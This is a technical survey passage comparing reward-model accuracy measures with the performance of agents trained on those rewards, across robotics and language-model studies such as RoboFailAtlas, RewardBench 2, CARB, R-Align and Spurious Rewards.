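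A simulated experiment suggests that a useful measure of reward accuracy has to include failures. A common check is whether the reward rises steadily through a video of a successful attempt. On this check, a version of Robometer trained only on progress labels had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a version also trained on comparisons. But the version trained on comparisons was better at ranking successes above failures, scoring 0.74 against 0.63, and adding failed attempts to its training data raised its score to 0.92. Agents trained on the version with failed attempts learned fastest on both tasks tested, over five random seeds. Liang and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can eventually learn from a reward that only signals success, so the better reward sped up learning without raising the final success rate much.

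### An exact reward and a weaker agent

In *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most accurate reward model did not train the best agent. The researchers collected 124,354 simulated robot episodes, most of them failures, and labelled part of the collection with what went wrong and when. They trained several reward models on this data and used each to fine-tune the same starting policy on five tasks. In the table, success detection is the probability that a randomly chosen successful episode scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, and progress error ranges from 0 to 1.

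| Reward | Progress error | Success detection | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 38.0% |
| The simulator's own success signal | – | exact | 40.8% |
| Predicted success | – | 0.997 | 38.6% |
| Predicted progress and success | 0.086 | 0.995 | 40.0% |
| The same, with penalties for predicted failures | 0.096 | 0.995 | 50.6% |

The simulator's signal is the true reward, since it also decides the scores in the last column. An agent trained on it did about ten percentage points worse than one trained on a reward with errors. The successful reward at each scoring point $k$ is

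$$r_k = \hat A_k - \hat A_{k-1} + d_k\hat T_k - \text{penalties}$$

where $\hat A$ is predicted progress, $\hat T$ is predicted success, and $d_k$ is 1 at the end of the episode and 0 before it. Without discounting, the changes in progress add up to the final progress minus the initial progress, much like potential shaping. The penalties are for failures such as losing hold of an object, and they total at most 0.15 per episode. They are small, but most of them arrive soon after the mistake. The simulator's signal arrives once, after as many as 400 steps, with no indication of which step caused the failure.

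That probably explains the advantage, although the evidence is limited. Each success rate covers 500 test scenes, so chance variation among scenes is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points. It could well explain the differences between 38.0%, 38.6%, 40.0% and 40.8%. But the researchers trained with only one random seed, and most of the gain came from two of the five tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also tested other groups' reward models on their own episodes. RoboReward 8B detected success with a probability of 0.52, barely better than guessing. A model that leads one benchmark can therefore be almost useless on another set of robot videos.

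### Ranking accuracy in language models

Language-model researchers seldom have true reward values to compare with. They usually have prompts for which people or checking programs have marked one response as better than the others. Ranking accuracy is the share of prompts for which the learned reward scores the better response highest. In the notation of Shang and colleagues, for prompts $x_i$ with a better response $y_i^+$ and worse responses $y_{i,k}^-$,

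$$\text{accuracy} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\Big[\hat r(x_i,y_i^+) > \max_k \hat r(x_i,y_{i,k}^-)\Big]$$

Like the fraction-of-timesteps error, this measure counts mistakes without measuring their size. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 count the same as scores of 1 and 0, although they would have different effects on training.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores about 25%. To test whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice, they used each of 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses per prompt from a fixed language model (best-of-N sampling), then graded the selected responses. The benchmark scores and the grades had a correlation of 0.87.

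They also used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Language model after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
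| Same model family, different prompts | 2 | 65.6, 66.7 | 58.5, 57.0 |
| Different model family | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first group, a reward model that scored 49.8 trained a slightly better language model than one that scored 68.7. The published scores give a correlation of −0.26 within this group, which for nine models is indistinguishable from zero. Across all 17 models, the correlation is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the reward model that scored 6.1.

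The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were also the best at choosing among 16 responses, but training on them barely improved the language model. The researchers built them from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but had different further training. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage, and they advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. The advice is sensible, but the evidence comes from three reward models built from the same model and tested with one policy. The researchers found the same pattern on four other benchmark measures, so it isn't specific to their own prompts.

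### Matching the benchmark to the task

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* that whether a more accurate reward model produced a better policy depended mostly on the choice of benchmark. They also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. They then tested the trained models on cultural knowledge and behaviour in several languages.

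Reward models' scores on M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark of general abilities, explained less than 10% of the variance in the results of the agents trained with them (a correlation below 0.32). For the same reward models and agents, scores on CARB, the researchers' own benchmark covering ten cultures, explained more than 60% (a correlation above 0.77). A reward model's accuracy on general questions is apparently a poor predictor of how well an agent trained with it will handle cultural ones.

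Some of CARB's advantage may come from GPT-4o, which helped to write, translate and check the benchmark and also graded two of the three final tests. A reward model that matches GPT-4o's preferences would do well on both the benchmark and those two tests. Zhang and colleagues also found that most reward models relied on surface features such as explicit cultural labels, so even a high CARB score doesn't guarantee cultural understanding.

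### The right choice for the wrong reason

Some reward models write an explanation before choosing the better response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks the explanations as well as the choices. In one of its examples, a reply to someone upset about a bad presentation is better because it is kind, but the reward model prefers it for its bullet points. The choice is correct, but an agent trained on it may learn to use bullet points.

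Two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost identical ranking accuracy on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same language model by reinforcement learning, the learned reward rose both times. However, the language model kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated badly when trained with RRM-32B. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had a faulty explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

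Lai and colleagues therefore propose a fidelity score, the share of comparisons with both a correct choice and a sound explanation. On HelpSteer3, the fidelity score correlated at 0.95 with the trained models' performance, compared with 0.37 for label accuracy, which counts correct choices regardless of explanation. The gap was similar on the other two benchmarks.

These figures appear to rest on only seven reward models, so a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.37 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. The published results for six of the models are below. "Label-trained" models were rewarded only for correct choices, while "R-Align" models were rewarded only when the choice was correct and the explanation was sound.

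| Reward model | Label accuracy | Fidelity score | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Label-trained 8B | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| R-Align 8B | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Label-trained 14B | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| R-Align 14B | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Among these six, performance has a correlation of 0.81 with label accuracy and 0.90 with fidelity, so the fidelity score is only a somewhat better guide. Most of the gap between 0.37 and 0.95 therefore comes from the seventh model, RRM-32B. Its failure is important because the fidelity score predicted it and label accuracy did not.

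The fidelity score also depends on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them. A reward model that gave a different but valid explanation could therefore score lower.

### Counting harmful mistakes more heavily

Shang and colleagues modify ranking accuracy differently, by accounting for how much harm each wrong ranking does, since reward errors can be harmless or even helpful. Across several data sets and the Llama, OLMo and Qwen model families, these harm-aware versions typically correlated better with a language model's performance after training than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation was still weak in some cases, and they acknowledge that evaluating reward models robustly remains difficult. The harm depends on what the policy is likely to produce, so the same reward model can score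 differently for different starting policies. That fits the finding that a reward model from another family can rank responses well and still train a policy poorly.

### Good agents from wrong rewards

An agent can also do well when the reward is wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from a fixed data set without trying anything new. On many standard data sets, these agents performed well even when the researchers replaced every reward with zero or the negative of its true value.

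This happens because offline algorithms are pessimistic about behaviour missing from the data. Suppose the data for the four-state world contain only the expert's route. Under the negated cost, X would have the lowest total cost, −10 against −1.9 for the expert's route. But a pessimistic agent treats the move to X as the worst possible option because it isn't in the data, so the agent follows the expert whatever the reward. If the data also included X, the agent would go there under the negated cost. The data sets in these experiments often favoured good behaviour in a similar way. For instance, an episode ends when a simulated walking robot falls, so an agent that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible learns not to fall.

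Random rewards can improve a language model too. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with rewards unrelated to its answers. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards should, on average, push the model towards and away from each response equally. The researchers attribute the remaining push to clipping, which limits how much one training update can change a response's probability and, in their analysis, favours responses the model already tends to give. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing out code, a habit associated with correct answers, and training made it do so more often.

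The effect mostly disappeared in the Llama and OLMo families, which lacked such a helpful habit. Training on uninformative rewards can also make a model worse, as it did for Qwen3 8B at Python in Plesner and colleagues' experiment. An agent's improvement is therefore weak evidence that its reward is accurate, unless the researchers also train an agent on a random or constant reward for comparison.

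### Why the correlations differ so much

Part of the disagreement is statistical. If rewards differ little in accuracy, other influences on training hide whatever effect accuracy has. Suppose the correlation is $r$ over a wide range of rewards, and a second study uses rewards whose accuracies are only $u$ times as spread out. If the underlying relationship is the same straight line with the same scatter, the second study should find a correlation of

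$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

The correlation of $r$ = 0.83 in the Robomimic experiment would fall to 0.35 if the rewards' accuracies had only a quarter of the spread. The label accuracies in the *R-Align* table span less than four percentage points, so a weak correlation there would not be surprising even if accuracy mattered a lot.

The strength of the optimisation may explain why the three top-scoring reward models in Malik and colleagues' study trained such poor agents, whereas a narrow range can't. Best-of-16 sampling stays fairly close to the original model, so the reward only has to be accurate on responses that model gives fairly often. PPO can move the model much further, towards responses that the benchmark didn't include and the original model didn't produce.

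Malik and colleagues report the best result from any point in training, which can hide this problem. A reward that helps at first and does damage later can look as good as one that keeps helping. Lai and colleagues tested the language model repeatedly during training, so they saw it get worse under RRM-32B while its learned reward was still rising.
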